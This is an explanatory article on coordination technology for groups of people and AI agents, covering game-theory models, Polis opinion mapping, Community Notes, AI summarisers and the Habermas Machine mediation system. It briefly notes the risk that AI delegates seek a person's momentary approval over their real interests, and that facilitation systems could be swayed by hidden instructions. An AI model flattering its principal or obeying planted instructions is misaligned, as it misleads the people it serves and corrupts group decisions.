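# Coordination technology for groups of people and AI agents

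## What coordination technology is, and the problems it addresses

Coordination technology is software, or a set of institutional rules, that helps several parties reach and keep a joint outcome that none of them could secure alone. The parties may be people, organisations or AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over several steps, such as sending messages or making purchases. Examples include a pledge website that charges nobody until enough people have signed up, an AI mediator that hears both sides of a quarrel and drafts a settlement, and an inspection scheme through which two governments check each other's compliance with a treaty. Voting rules and escrow accounts, which are far older than computers, also qualify.

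Coordination technology can be roughly distinguished from ordinary project-management software by whether the parties are free to say no. Programs such as Asana, Trello and Basecamp serve a team that already has a goal, a membership list and usually a boss. *Coordination Technology for Active Support Networks* (Rosenschein and Davies, 2018) surveyed tools of this sort while looking for software that would suit loose networks of clients, volunteers and professionals. The tools that let one user give a task to another did not seem to require the second user to accept it before it appeared on their to-do list. That is reasonable in an office, where employees have already agreed to do what managers ask, but volunteers have made no such agreement. The paper describes a program called BranchTime, which replaces the assignment with a "handoff" that the recipient must accept or decline. The distinction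 depends more on how a product is used than on the product itself, since a neighbourhood group can use a task board to collect voluntary commitments.

### Why groups fail

Parties that are free to refuse an agreement often do, even when all of them would be better off if everyone accepted it. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguish the main reasons.

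One coordination problem is the stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Here A and B each decide whether to join a common project. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays out | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will join, A does best by joining too, getting 4 instead of 3. If B stays out, A gets nothing for joining and 2 for staying out. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely A thinks B is to join. Let *p* be that probability. On average, joining gives A 4*p*, and staying out gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Joining is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. If A has no idea what B will do and sets *p* at one half, A expects 2 from joining and 2.5 from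 staying out, so A stays out. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, though neither was greedy. This is a coordination problem in the strict sense, because each party would do its part if it were sure that enough others would.

Now raise the 3 to 5, so that staying out while the other joins becomes the best result of all.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
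| A joins | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A stays out | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. If B joins with probability *p*, staying out is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, to A. Joining is worth more only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible, so A does better by staying out whatever B does. Even a guarantee that B will join does not help, because A would then get 5 by staying out. Both parties still end up with 2 instead of 4.

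With many parties, the same structure produces the free-rider problem, in which each party gains by leaving the effort to others, even when it is sure they will do their part. Suppose ten firms can each pay 10 towards a shared facility, and every 10 paid brings a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, including the payer. If all pay, each receives 20 for its 10, a net gain of 10. A firm that doesn't pay while the other nine do gains 18. Every firm therefore has the same incentive not to pay.

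Information can be enough to solve a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma can be solved only by changing the payoffs. Suppose A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma and both promise to join, and whoever breaks the promise loses 3 if caught, which has a one-in-two chance of happening. The expected penalty is 1.5, so staying out is now worth 0.5 + 3*p*, and joining is better once *p* is above one half. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, and an easier one than the original. If the chance of detection falls to one in four, the expected penalty drops to 0.75. That is less than the extra 1 that A gains by cheating a partner who joins, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A large fine can therefore have no effect if breaches are unlikely to be noticed.

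Outsiders can rarely observe the payoffs directly. A party that says it would join if the others did may be truthfully describing a stag hunt, or may be hoping to get the payoff of 5 by defecting while the others cooperate.

In both tables, the parties have also already found each other, know what each of them wants and can talk at no cost. Real groups fall short on all three. The failure to find each other is easy to overlook, because a deal that nobody proposed leaves no trace. It also affects some groups more than others. A small clique with a clear common interest usually knows its own members, while thousands of people with a diffuse interest may never discover that they share it.

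Groups also have trouble coordinating when members don't know each other's preferences. If a seller would accept 60 for something and a buyer would pay up to 80, any price in between leaves both better off. But if the buyer admits to 80, the seller may ask for 79. So the seller claims to need at least 85, the buyer claims to be willing to pay at most 55, and sometimes they miss a deal that both wanted. In larger groups, preferences often stay unknown simply because nobody asked the members what they wanted, or because a questionnaire left out the option most of them would have chosen.

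People who want the same outcome may still fail to coordinate without common knowledge, which is something that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The extra layers matter in the stag hunt. Suppose an organiser sends A and B a notice to join on Monday, each copy has a 60 per cent chance of arriving, independently of the other, and a party without a notice stays home. If A receives the notice, A knows that B will join only if B received one too, so *p*, the probability that B joins, is at most 0.6. That is below the 2/3 A needs, so A stays home. In the 36 per cent of cases where both notices arrive, both parties know about a plan that would benefit them, but neither joins. If the organiser instead announces the plan in a room where A and B can see each other listening, this obstacle disappears, although neither has learned anything new about the plan.

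Bargaining also takes time and money. If every pair in a group needs to talk, ten people need 45 conversations and three hundred need 44,850. A deal that would bring each member 50 isn't worth reaching if the meetings and lawyers cost each member 100, and groups in this position often settle for whatever the loudest few propose.

The last problem is promises that nobody can check. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle rapid AI progress, points out in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that all the decision-makers may be happy with an agreement if they could trust everyone to follow it. Checking is difficult too, because the party under inspection may have to open its files to a rival, and a government or company with secrets may prefer no agreement to that.

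### How the idea took shape

The modern study of these problems grew out of groupware, software that people began writing in the 1980s to help office teams work together. Malone and Crowston (1990), in *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work*, proposed that designers of groupware should borrow from economics, linguistics, organisation theory and computer science, which had all been studying coordination under different names. They credited earlier attempts, including the Coordinator, a program based on the ideas of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores that helped people make requests and commitments and keep track of them. They defined coordination broadly as working together harmoniously, but insisted that this included conflict, because departments that fight over a budget may still produce a good product together.

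Four years later, Malone and Crowston's *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* shortened the definition of coordination to "managing dependencies between activities". Activities that don't depend on each other don't need coordinating. The paper lists common kinds of dependency and processes that can manage each. For example, three workers who need the same machine can use it in order of arrival, follow a schedule, let a manager decide, or bid for it. The same few dependencies occur in factories, computer networks and markets, so a designer can look up a dependency and try a different process for managing it.

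In *Coordination Theory*, Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005) counted nearly 300 papers and dissertations that had cited or applied the approach. They also addressed the complaint that it was not a theory, since it contained no laws and made no predictions. They conceded part of this and called it a "pattern model", which explains a case by showing that it fits a known pattern. For the failures in the payoff tables, the more serious limitation is that Malone and Crowston's list of dependencies has no entry for a party that would rather not do its part, although they knew that motives and incentives matter more among people than among computer programs.

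Later writers used the term in opposing ways. Rosenschein and Davies, who put "coordination technology" in their title, sorted joint action by how much the participants disagree about facts and about aims. In their scheme, people who disagree only about facts argue, those who disagree only about aims negotiate, and those who disagree about both need deliberation, a discussion in which they weigh information and reasons before deciding. Rosenschein and Davies reserved the word "coordination" for the case with little conflict of either kind, where people mainly need clear and efficient communication. They chose this case because it is the simplest, and because calling a solution "intelligent" is least controversial when almost everyone would agree that the result is an improvement. A stag hunt is close to this case, but the haggling buyer and seller and the prisoner's dilemma fall outside it.

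Forethought went the other way and put conflict at the centre. Its 2025 paper grouped automated negotiation, treaty verification and "structured transparency" (letting others learn specific facts about an activity without seeing everything) as "coordination-enabling applications" of AI. In February 2026, in *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, it outlined six tools in two clusters, three for coordination and three for assurance and privacy. It then put all six under one name in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, arranged roughly from the most to the least achievable with present technology:

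- *Fast facilitation*: an AI system interviews the members of a group, shows them where they agree and differ, and proposes decisions that all can live with.
- *Automated negotiation*: AI systems bargain on behalf of each side, with a neutral system in the middle looking for a deal.
- *Arbitrarily easy arbitration*: neutral AI adjudicators settle disputes cheaply and quickly.
- *Background networking*: software looks for people who would gain from knowing each other and introduces them, perhaps before they think of searching.
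- *Structured transparency for democratic oversight*: AI systems compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report mismatches without publishing the records.
- *Confidential monitoring and verification*: an AI auditor examines one party's secret data and tells the other only whether the first is keeping the deal.

Two further technologies support the six:

- *AI delegates and preference elicitation*: software learns what a person wants, by interview or from existing writings, and acts for that person.
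- *Charter tech*: analysis of voting procedures, charters and treaties shows how the rules are likely to play out, including ways in which somebody could abuse them.

Forethought argues for building coordination technology because people leave mutually beneficial trades unmade and spend heavily on conflicts that leave everyone poorer. Better coordination could raise productivity, help nations avoid wars and let large groups resist exploitation by small ones. More urgently, competition pushes AI developers to race, and Forethought thinks they would be much more likely to choose caution if they could coordinate, provided caution is in fact in their shared interest. Because the same tools can also help cartels and plotters, Forethought wants to speed up only selected, "defense-favoured" versions.

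This argument rests on plausibility and has not yet been tested in a trial. The payoff tables show where it could fail. If every developer would slow down provided that its rivals did, trustworthy information about those rivals would help a great deal. If each would rather keep racing while the others wait, information alone would achieve nothing, and slowing down would depend on verification and penalties, where Forethought itself considers the technology least ready.

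### What AI changes

Groups have used mediators, auditors and matchmakers for centuries, and AI could make these services cheap. In 1994, Malone and Crowston considered the effects of cheaper coordination by comparing it with transport. When trains arrived, people first took them in place of carriages, then travelled more, and eventually built suburbs that could not have existed without them. Malone and Crowston also described a company that used a computer conferencing system to help remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later, it had created almost as many new posts at the same grade for staff specialists. One possible explanation is that cheap communication had freed resources for analysis that nobody would previously have undertaken. Groups with AI tools may likewise coordinate more without spending any less on it. Malone and Crowston added that more coordination is not always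 worth its cost.

The most immediate change is that software can now interpret the reasons people give in their own words. Older tools could count votes and ticked boxes, but somebody had to read the reasons, and with three hundred participants hardly anyone did. A language model can interview all three hundred at once and summarize their answers, so the group needs three hundred short conversations instead of the 44,850 it would take for every pair to talk. Forethought judges this the most feasible of its sketches, but says nobody should be able to get their way by lying to the system or slipping it hidden instructions.

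AI delegates address a different problem, the limited time and attention of the principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for). A delegate can explore hundreds of possible partners or bargains, far more than a busy person would, and report back the few worth considering. It is only useful if it pursues the right goals for the principal. Forethought considers it an unsolved problem that AI systems may seek a person's momentary approval at the expense of their real interests, though it thinks present systems are good enough for many low-stakes jobs.

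The third change, and the least mature, is an intermediary that can keep secrets. A human inspector can't forget a rival's files at will, but an AI auditor could read them, answer the agreed questions and then have its copy erased. Similarly, a mediator could learn that a seller will accept as little as 60 and a buyer will pay up to 80, and announce only that a deal is possible. Forethought accepts that the security needed for high-stakes use does not exist today. Even with a perfectly discreet mediator, impossibility theorems in economics imply that some parties will sometimes gain by misstating their position, unless the designers give up many good deals. The realistic aim is to make such lying rarely worthwhile.

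A coordination tool may not help a group if it addresses the wrong cause of failure. For example, a public count of pledges can help people cooperate in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it mostly lets free riders see how many others have pledged. The table lists the kind of tool that addresses each cause.

| Cause of failure | How it looks from inside the group | Kind of tool that treats it |
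|---|---|---|
| The parties have not found each other | Nobody proposes the deal | Background networking and matchmaking |
| Unknown preferences | Proposals miss what members want, or both sides bluff | Opinion mapping, AI facilitation, confidential mediators |
| No common knowledge | Everyone privately agrees and nobody moves | Public statements and visible counts of support |
| Fear of joining alone (stag hunt) | "We would if they would" | Assurance contracts, which bind only if enough others also pledge |
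| Free riding (prisoner's dilemma) | Members praise the project and leave the work to others | Binding agreements with checks and penalties |
| Cost of bargaining | Talks drag on, or never start | AI delegates, automated negotiation, cheap arbitration |
| Promises that nobody can check | Parties accept the terms but do not trust each other | Confidential monitoring, structured transparency |
| Rules with unforeseen effects | A procedure rewards those who exploit it | Charter tech |

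## Finding out what a large group thinks

An opinion poll can reach thousands of people, but they can answer only the pollster's questions. A public comment period lets people raise whatever they like, but somebody has to read it all. Polis, an open-source web program dating from 2012, tries to avoid both problems. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and the software finds which people tend to vote alike and where people who vote differently still agree. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) identifies 293 such conversations. Their organisers ranged from public bodies in Finland to a German political movement that drew 33,547 participants.

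### How Polis draws a map of opinion

In a Polis conversation, the organiser describes a topic and supplies some opening statements. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass. Participants can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to other people's. The developers' paper on their method, *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), explains that leaving out reply threads makes it harder for one person to drag the conversation off topic.

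The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Suppose four residents of a town are voting on traffic. Polis records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. A dash here marks a statement the person never saw.

| | Close the high street to cars | Keep parking free | Run buses later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | – |
| Ben | 1 | – | 1 |
| Cora | −1 | 1 | 1 |
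| Dev | – | 1 | 0 |

Real tables are often mostly gaps, because people leave after a few minutes while new statements keep arriving. The next step can't handle gaps, so the software fills each one with the average of the votes on that statement. Ana gets 0.67 for later buses, because the others voted 1, 1 and 0. The software leaves out anybody who cast fewer than seven votes, since a row made almost entirely of averages would put them in the middle of the map whatever their views.

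Each person now has one number per statement, perhaps a hundred or more, but a map can show only two. To reduce them to two, Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that finds the directions in which people differ most. In the example, people who want the street closed tend to oppose free parking, so a person's place on a single line, from most to least in favour of cars, predicts both votes fairly well. The buses hardly affect that line because almost everyone likes them. The line that accounts for most of the differences becomes the horizontal axis, and the line that accounts for most of what remains becomes the vertical axis.

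People who voted on few statements still appear too close to the centre, because Polis fills the rest of their row with averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements they voted on), so someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far out. The developers admit this correction is somewhat ad hoc.

Finally, the software sorts the points on the map into opinion groups by k-means clustering. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that does best at keeping people close to their own group and far from the others. The groups come from the votes alone, so nobody has to state their party or age.

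This seems closer to a survey whose respondents write the questions than to the deliberation at scale that Small and colleagues describe, since participants never have to hear or answer anyone's reasons. *Computing Consensus* (2026), an anthropological critique, argues that the technologists behind Polis are promoting a particular idea of democracy along with a tool for it.

### Ranking by agreement across groups

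Counting heads would let the biggest group have its way. Polis therefore offers a score that its developers call group-informed consensus. For each group, take

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiply the results together. The fraction estimates how likely a random member of the group is to agree. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, explains the added 1 and 2. They start every estimate at one half, which avoids dividing by zero when nobody has voted and keeps a handful of early votes from counting as unanimity.

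Suppose a conversation has two groups, of 60 and 20 people, and everyone has voted on both of these statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 60 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 58 | 4 | 77.5% | 59/62 × 5/22 ≈ 0.22 |
| Y | 42 | 14 | 70% | 43/62 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

X wins a straight vote, but Y ranks above it with more than twice its score. The smaller group's dislike of X is enough to give it a low score, however much the other 60 like it. This method, called bridging, ranks statements by their support across opposed groups instead of their total support.

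The ranking is only as reliable as the groups. Suppose the same 80 people were reshuffled into two groups of 40, with 31 in each agreeing with X and 28 in each agreeing with Y. X would now score 0.58 and Y 0.48, so X would come out ahead although nobody had changed a vote. Polis would not draw groups that arbitrary, but its groups are less certain than its map suggests. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number from Polis in 42 of them. One reason is that Polis starts each calculation from the result of the last, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't claim that his numbers are better, only that a finding such as "the public fell into two camps" partly reflects the software. Polis also never looks for fewer than two groups, so it will usually divide even a public that agrees. Gelauff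 advises organisers to redo the grouping themselves once voting has closed.

People may not feel best represented by what Polis picks out. In a randomised trial on a nationally representative sample (Venkat 2024, cited by Gelauff), participants felt better represented by a summary from a voting-theory algorithm than by the one from Polis.

Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts, looks for notes that people with different views find helpful, without sorting those people into groups. Contributors rate whether a proposed note is helpful. The algorithm uses only these ratings to place each contributor and each note on a scale, which in practice tends to run from political left to right. It then models every rating as a sum of four parts: the average across all notes, the rater's tendency to rate notes as helpful, the match between the rater's position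 and the note's, and a remainder attributed to the note itself. A note appears to everyone under the post only if its remainder is high enough.

Suppose, for simplicity, that contributors don't differ in generosity, that each sits at either −1 or +1 on the scale, and that the average rating is 0.5. At +1, 90 per cent of contributors rate note P "helpful", but only 10 per cent do at −1. On each side, 70 per cent rate note Q "helpful". If nine in ten raters are at +1, P has 82 per cent support and Q only 70. But position fully explains P's ratings (0.5, plus or minus 0.4 depending on the side), which leaves P a remainder of zero. Q has a remainder of 0.2, so it ranks higher. The drawback is that an accurate note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, because the algorithm measures agreement rather than accuracy.

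### When people answer in their own words

Polis doesn't process language, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without any changes, and Small and colleagues point out that the same mathematics would work on pictures. But a person still has to read the statements, which one of the project's founding members, quoted in Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, called "a really painful, laborious, sometimes costly task". Newer tools use language models to read the statements, and they differ mainly in whether anybody votes.

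Remesh, a commercial platform, is the closest to Polis. Participants answer an open question in their own words and then vote on a sample of other people's answers, while software estimates how they would have voted on the rest. Organisers see the results broken down by demographic segment. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which describes policy-making through dialogues of this kind, ranks answers by the lowest agreement in any group, with groups based on age, gender, religion, race and party. Under that rule, X would get 20 per cent and Y 70. This minimum and the product used by Polis can favour different answers. An answer with 80 per cent support in one group and 60 in another beats an answer with 65 in both under the product (0.48 against 0.42), but loses under the minimum. One advantage of demographic groups is that they do not shift with every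 new vote, but they can hide a split within each group, such as drivers against cyclists.

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, analyses existing text, such as interview transcripts or survey answers. A language model breaks the text into claims and sorts them by topic, and the report links claims to the words people used. Since nobody votes, the organiser learns how many people raised a point but not how many others would agree with it.

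Sensemaker comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and can analyse a finished Polis conversation. Google's Gemini model groups the statements by topic and writes the summary, and the votes show how much agreement each statement had. This seems the safest of the three approaches, because a reader who doubts the summary can check it against the vote counts.

### From Taipei to Bowling Green

Polis owes much of its fame to a 2015 consultation about Uber. vTaiwan, an open consultation process that civic technologists set up after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement protests, invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public to vote on how to regulate the service. Close to 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant or repetitive statements, leaving 98. Applying the seven-vote rule left 1,238 participants.

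The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. Small and colleagues report that the horizontal axis of the map accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in votes and the vertical axis for 6.2 per cent, so the map left out more than 70 per cent of the variation. Both groups nevertheless wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. The wording of statements mattered a good deal. Uber's opponents tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxi service could improve. A fixed questionnaire with only the blunter statement would have recorded disagreement.

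Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit vTaiwan with more than 200,000 participants and a role in 26 pieces of legislation, but People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives 200,000 as the size of its mailing list in 2020. The Taiwanese government moved Polis into Join, its own participation platform, and no longer directly supports vTaiwan. Five to seven active volunteers now run vTaiwan, with about 50 people at a typical event, and their coordinator says they have no figures on how many policies they have shaped. The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* finds the record disappointing but not unusual. On Madrid's platform, Decide Madrid, residents had submitted 28,000 proposals since 2015, and only one had become policy.

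A more recent deployment was in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where Warren County is planning for growth from about 150,000 people to a projected 233,000 by 2050. For 33 days in February and March 2025, residents used Polis to say what they wanted the area to become. According to the published results, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 of them cast 1,034,868 votes. They submitted about 4,000 ideas, which Sensemaker sorted into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Apolitical's *using ai to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* calls this Jigsaw's first large-scale use of Sensemaker in a live consultation and says the tool did in minutes what would have taken a team days or weeks.

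Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (April 2026) sets out nine priority initiatives. One is to develop the riverfront, an idea that had received over 80 per cent positive feedback, according to the county's chief executive in the Bowling Green Daily News article *What Could BG Be?*. It is hard to tell how much the votes influenced the plan, because the eight volunteer groups that wrote the recommendations combined the public's ideas with their own. Still, the county has published a plan that residents can compare with their votes, which is more than most such exercises produce. Jigsaw has since started a national project on the same model.

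One of the organisers told StateScoop that a high proportion of the statements had 80 per cent agreement or more, and took this as a sign that people agree more often than they think. That may be right, but the result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people tend to write statements that others can easily accept, such as calls for better roads. Across Gelauff's 119 conversations, 82 per cent of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis has also shown popular statements more often. It chooses each person's next statement at random, with weights that favour new statements, ones that separate people on the map, and ones that many agree with. Under the rule in force from 2018 to early 2025, a statement with ten agrees had 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagrees, so unpopular statements soon rarely appeared. A programming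 error then gave every statement equal weight until July 2026.

### Who turns up

An organiser first has to decide whom to invite, and an open link attracts whoever cares enough to click on it. The Bowling Green turnout was remarkable, at about one in 19 county residents, but they were not a random sample, and a large number of votes does not correct for that.

Organisers can rarely detect self-selection from votes alone, so they need to ask participants about themselves and compare the answers with a census. vTaiwan's volunteers noticed that most participants were between 20 and 40 and highly educated, so they let people from other cities and backgrounds join online. For the Uber consultation, the facilitators bought Facebook advertisements to reach a mix of regions and genders. A stronger remedy is to recruit a representative sample, as Anthropic did with roughly a thousand US adults for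 a consultation on rules for its language models. Austria's national climate assembly was a smaller body that met over six weekends, and the country ran five open Polis conversations alongside it, with more than 5,000 people, to give it input from the wider public.

Bridging helps a little here. If twice as many people from the group of 60 had turned up with the same opinions, X would rise from 77.5 to about 86 per cent overall, but its score would stay at 0.22. Bridging protects only people who turned up in large enough numbers to form a group, so those who stayed away have no veto.

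Running the consultation again a year later raises another difficulty, because a shift in the results may mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) looked at this in Austin, Texas, where the city had asked residents about its budget, including the police, in 2020 and 2021. A follow-up survey asked respondents directly how their views had moved. Those who wanted more police funding said that their ideal force had grown, and those who wanted less said that it had shrunk. Self-reported change is not very reliable evidence, but without the follow-up there would be none. (Polis also recognises people by a browser cookie, so one person may count as several even without any intent to cheat.)

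### Opening statements and thin votes

The median organiser in Gelauff's data wrote 23 statements before opening the conversation. In Bowling Green, the website began with statements from a pilot among the volunteer groups, so local leaders had some say in where the conversation started. Opening statements usually meet more disagreement than participants' own (29 per cent of votes, against 17 per cent). Organisers may be writing contentious statements deliberately, which is arguably their job. Small and colleagues advise against leading or yes-or-no prompts such as "Should we ban all guns?" and recommend broad ones such as "What problems are you facing?" They also say that Polis is poor at ranking priorities, since a participant can agree with everything.

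Organisers also have to decide how to moderate new statements. They can approve each one before anyone sees it, or let everything through and remove things later, and Gelauff found the two policies about equally common. Moderation can be abused, and The Computational Democracy Project itself warns organisers of the danger of "engineering false consensus". In Gelauff's data, rejected statements drew more passes than others with similar numbers of votes, but not significantly more disagreement. This is more consistent with moderators removing muddled statements than with moderators silencing unpopular ones.

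When an organiser lets in more statements, participants vote on a smaller share of them. In conversations with a small, nearly fixed set of statements, the median participant voted on 93 per cent of those available, compared with 15 per cent where statements kept coming. In Bowling Green the average participant cast about 131 votes, but these votes covered only about 3 per cent of the possible pairs of participant and statement. At least a quarter of participants in Gelauff's sample cast six votes or fewer on their first visit, and few came back. The seven-vote rule leaves most of these people off the map.

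Having few votes on a statement also distorts the consensus ranking. With two groups, a statement that nobody has voted on scores ½ × ½, or 0.25, which puts it above X. If three people in each group vote on it and all agree, it scores 0.64 and beats Y, which 56 out of 80 people support. An organiser should read the number of votes next to every score and ignore statements below some minimum. Polis gives new statements extra weight so that they collect votes quickly. Some analysts estimate the missing votes from those of similar people, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes, though this works worst for people whose views are least like anybody else's. Keeping the set of statements small is simpler. Polis's developers put the minimum size at dozens of people and tens of statements.

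### What the summary leaves out

A language model that summarises thousands of comments may drop the ones that few people made, and the summary will read just as smoothly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models for this. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked every respondent whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented those who said it did less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by 0.07.

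The researchers then used software to identify people whose opinions were unusual in content. These were almost entirely different people from those who felt they were in a minority, but they too were worse represented, by 0.03 to 0.04. Random groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002. Giving the models more opinions did not help much either, as quality stopped improving at around 100.

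These results call for some caution because a trained model did the scoring. It learned from 3,600 human judgements, and its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48 on another 900 held back for testing. That is far better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose chatbot in the comparison, but still a loose match. The 18 models are also at least a generation old. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, since a summary has to leave something out and rare opinions are the easiest to omit.

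Rewording statements can also distort them. vTaiwan's volunteers once had an AI system remove emotional language from participants' statements. One statement contained a Mandarin word that can mean an ordinary driver or a person who collects cash for fraudsters, and the system rewrote it as "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which baffled the locals. People Powered reports that vTaiwan now has participants vote on AI-written summaries of what each camp believes. This is probably the best check available, and it works best if each camp's members judge the summary of their own view, because a majority may approve a caricature of its opponents. Organisers can also take a sample of dissenting comments and check whether the summary reflects them, which takes an afternoon.

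Model-written comments may be a poor substitute for comments from people when an organiser is short of participants. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones. Sixty per cent of the models' claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of the humans' claims. Only 0.8 per cent of the models' claims drew on experience.

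## Drafting a statement that a divided group can accept

Opinion mapping shows a group where its members agree, but somebody still has to write a text that they would sign. Human mediators do this by listening to each side, drafting a compromise, hearing complaints and drafting again. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), a team led from Google DeepMind, described in *Science* a system of language models that does the same. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German theorist who based his account of democracy on people reaching understanding through communication.

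### From opinions to a draft

A session starts with a question, such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each member of a small group (up to five people in the experiments) writes a paragraph stating their position and reasons. The members never talk to one another. One language model reads all the paragraphs and writes a batch of candidate statements, perhaps 32, each meant to express what the group could say together.

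Another model then predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on what that person wrote. The system turns the predictions into a ranking for each person and counts the rankings as votes. Several of the developers call this a simulated election in a later review of their own work, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The participants then rank the leading candidates themselves. Everyone writes a critique of the winner, the system drafts new candidates based on the critiques, and the group ranks those too. Finally, each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

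The election seems to matter more than the drafting. When the developers tested the system's components, they found that predicting and counting votes did the most to win people's support. The model that made the predictions was small and already dated in 2024, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because the developers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings. An organiser who only asks a chatbot to write a compromise is therefore not using the system that the experiments tested. Today's chatbots may have closed the gap in prediction. An organiser can easily check this by asking a chatbot to predict how people will rank some statements, then having those people rank them.

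### Counting the predicted votes

The Habermas Machine picks its winner by the Schulze method, a rule for combining rankings. Suppose five people have written about the voting age and the system is choosing among three statements:

- P: lower the voting age to 16 for all elections.
- Q: lower it to 16 for local elections, then review the results.
- R: keep it at 18.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
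|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | P | Q | R |
| 2 | R | Q | P |
| 1 | Q | P | R |

The method compares the statements two at a time. Three people prefer Q to P and two prefer P to Q, so Q beats P by 3 to 2. Q and P each beat R by 3 to 2. Q wins because it beats both other statements, even though the fewest people rank it first.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of seven, suppose three people rank the statements P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. P beats Q by 5 to 2 and Q beats R by 5 to 2, but R beats P by 4 to 3, so the majorities form a cycle. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest win. The chain from P through Q to R has a strength of 5, while R's direct win over P has a strength of 4, so P ranks above R. P also ranks above Q, because P's direct win over Q has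 a strength of 5, while the only chain from Q to P goes through R and has a strength of 4. P therefore wins, even though four of the seven people prefer R to P.

This doesn't work when only five people rank three statements without ties. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three victories in a circle, so the winning sides get at most ten votes in total. Each victory needs at least three votes, so at least two of them are by 3 to 2 and there is no single narrowest one. The result is a tie for first place, and the organiser should decide beforehand how to break it.

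An earlier version of the system combined predicted strengths of agreement instead of rankings. This is simpler to compute, but it assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and it rewards people who exaggerate.

### What the experiments found

The *Science* study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. In one comparison, people acting as mediators also wrote statements for the groups. Participants preferred the machine's statements and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, puts the share who preferred them at more than 56 per cent, a modest lead over the 50 per cent that indifference would produce. The difference in speed is more striking, as the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

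Groups were also less divided after a session than before it. *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, a newsletter article by Pearce that is sceptical of the idea, quotes the study's finding that this did not happen when participants exchanged views without a mediator. Participants approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had put in.

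The researchers converted the texts into numerical representations of their meaning and compared them to see whose views the statements reflected. The first drafts gave the majority and the minority weight in proportion to their numbers, while the revised drafts gave the minority more. The extra weight may be desirable in a statement that everybody has to live with, but it also gives people a reason to save their demands for the critique.

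The developers had trained the system on a convenience sample of 2,110 people, too few of them over 65. They then repeated the experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly, whose participants matched the UK population demographically, and got similar results. In surveys afterwards, participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Nothing they agreed on would become policy, and the developers ask whether people would take part in good faith if the result had real consequences.

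### Trials of AI facilitators in live discussions

The developers' 2026 review reports no new experiment. The later trials with control groups mostly test a different kind of tool, a language model that joins a live discussion and is meant to improve it. Their results conflict, probably because the discussion groups had different problems to solve.

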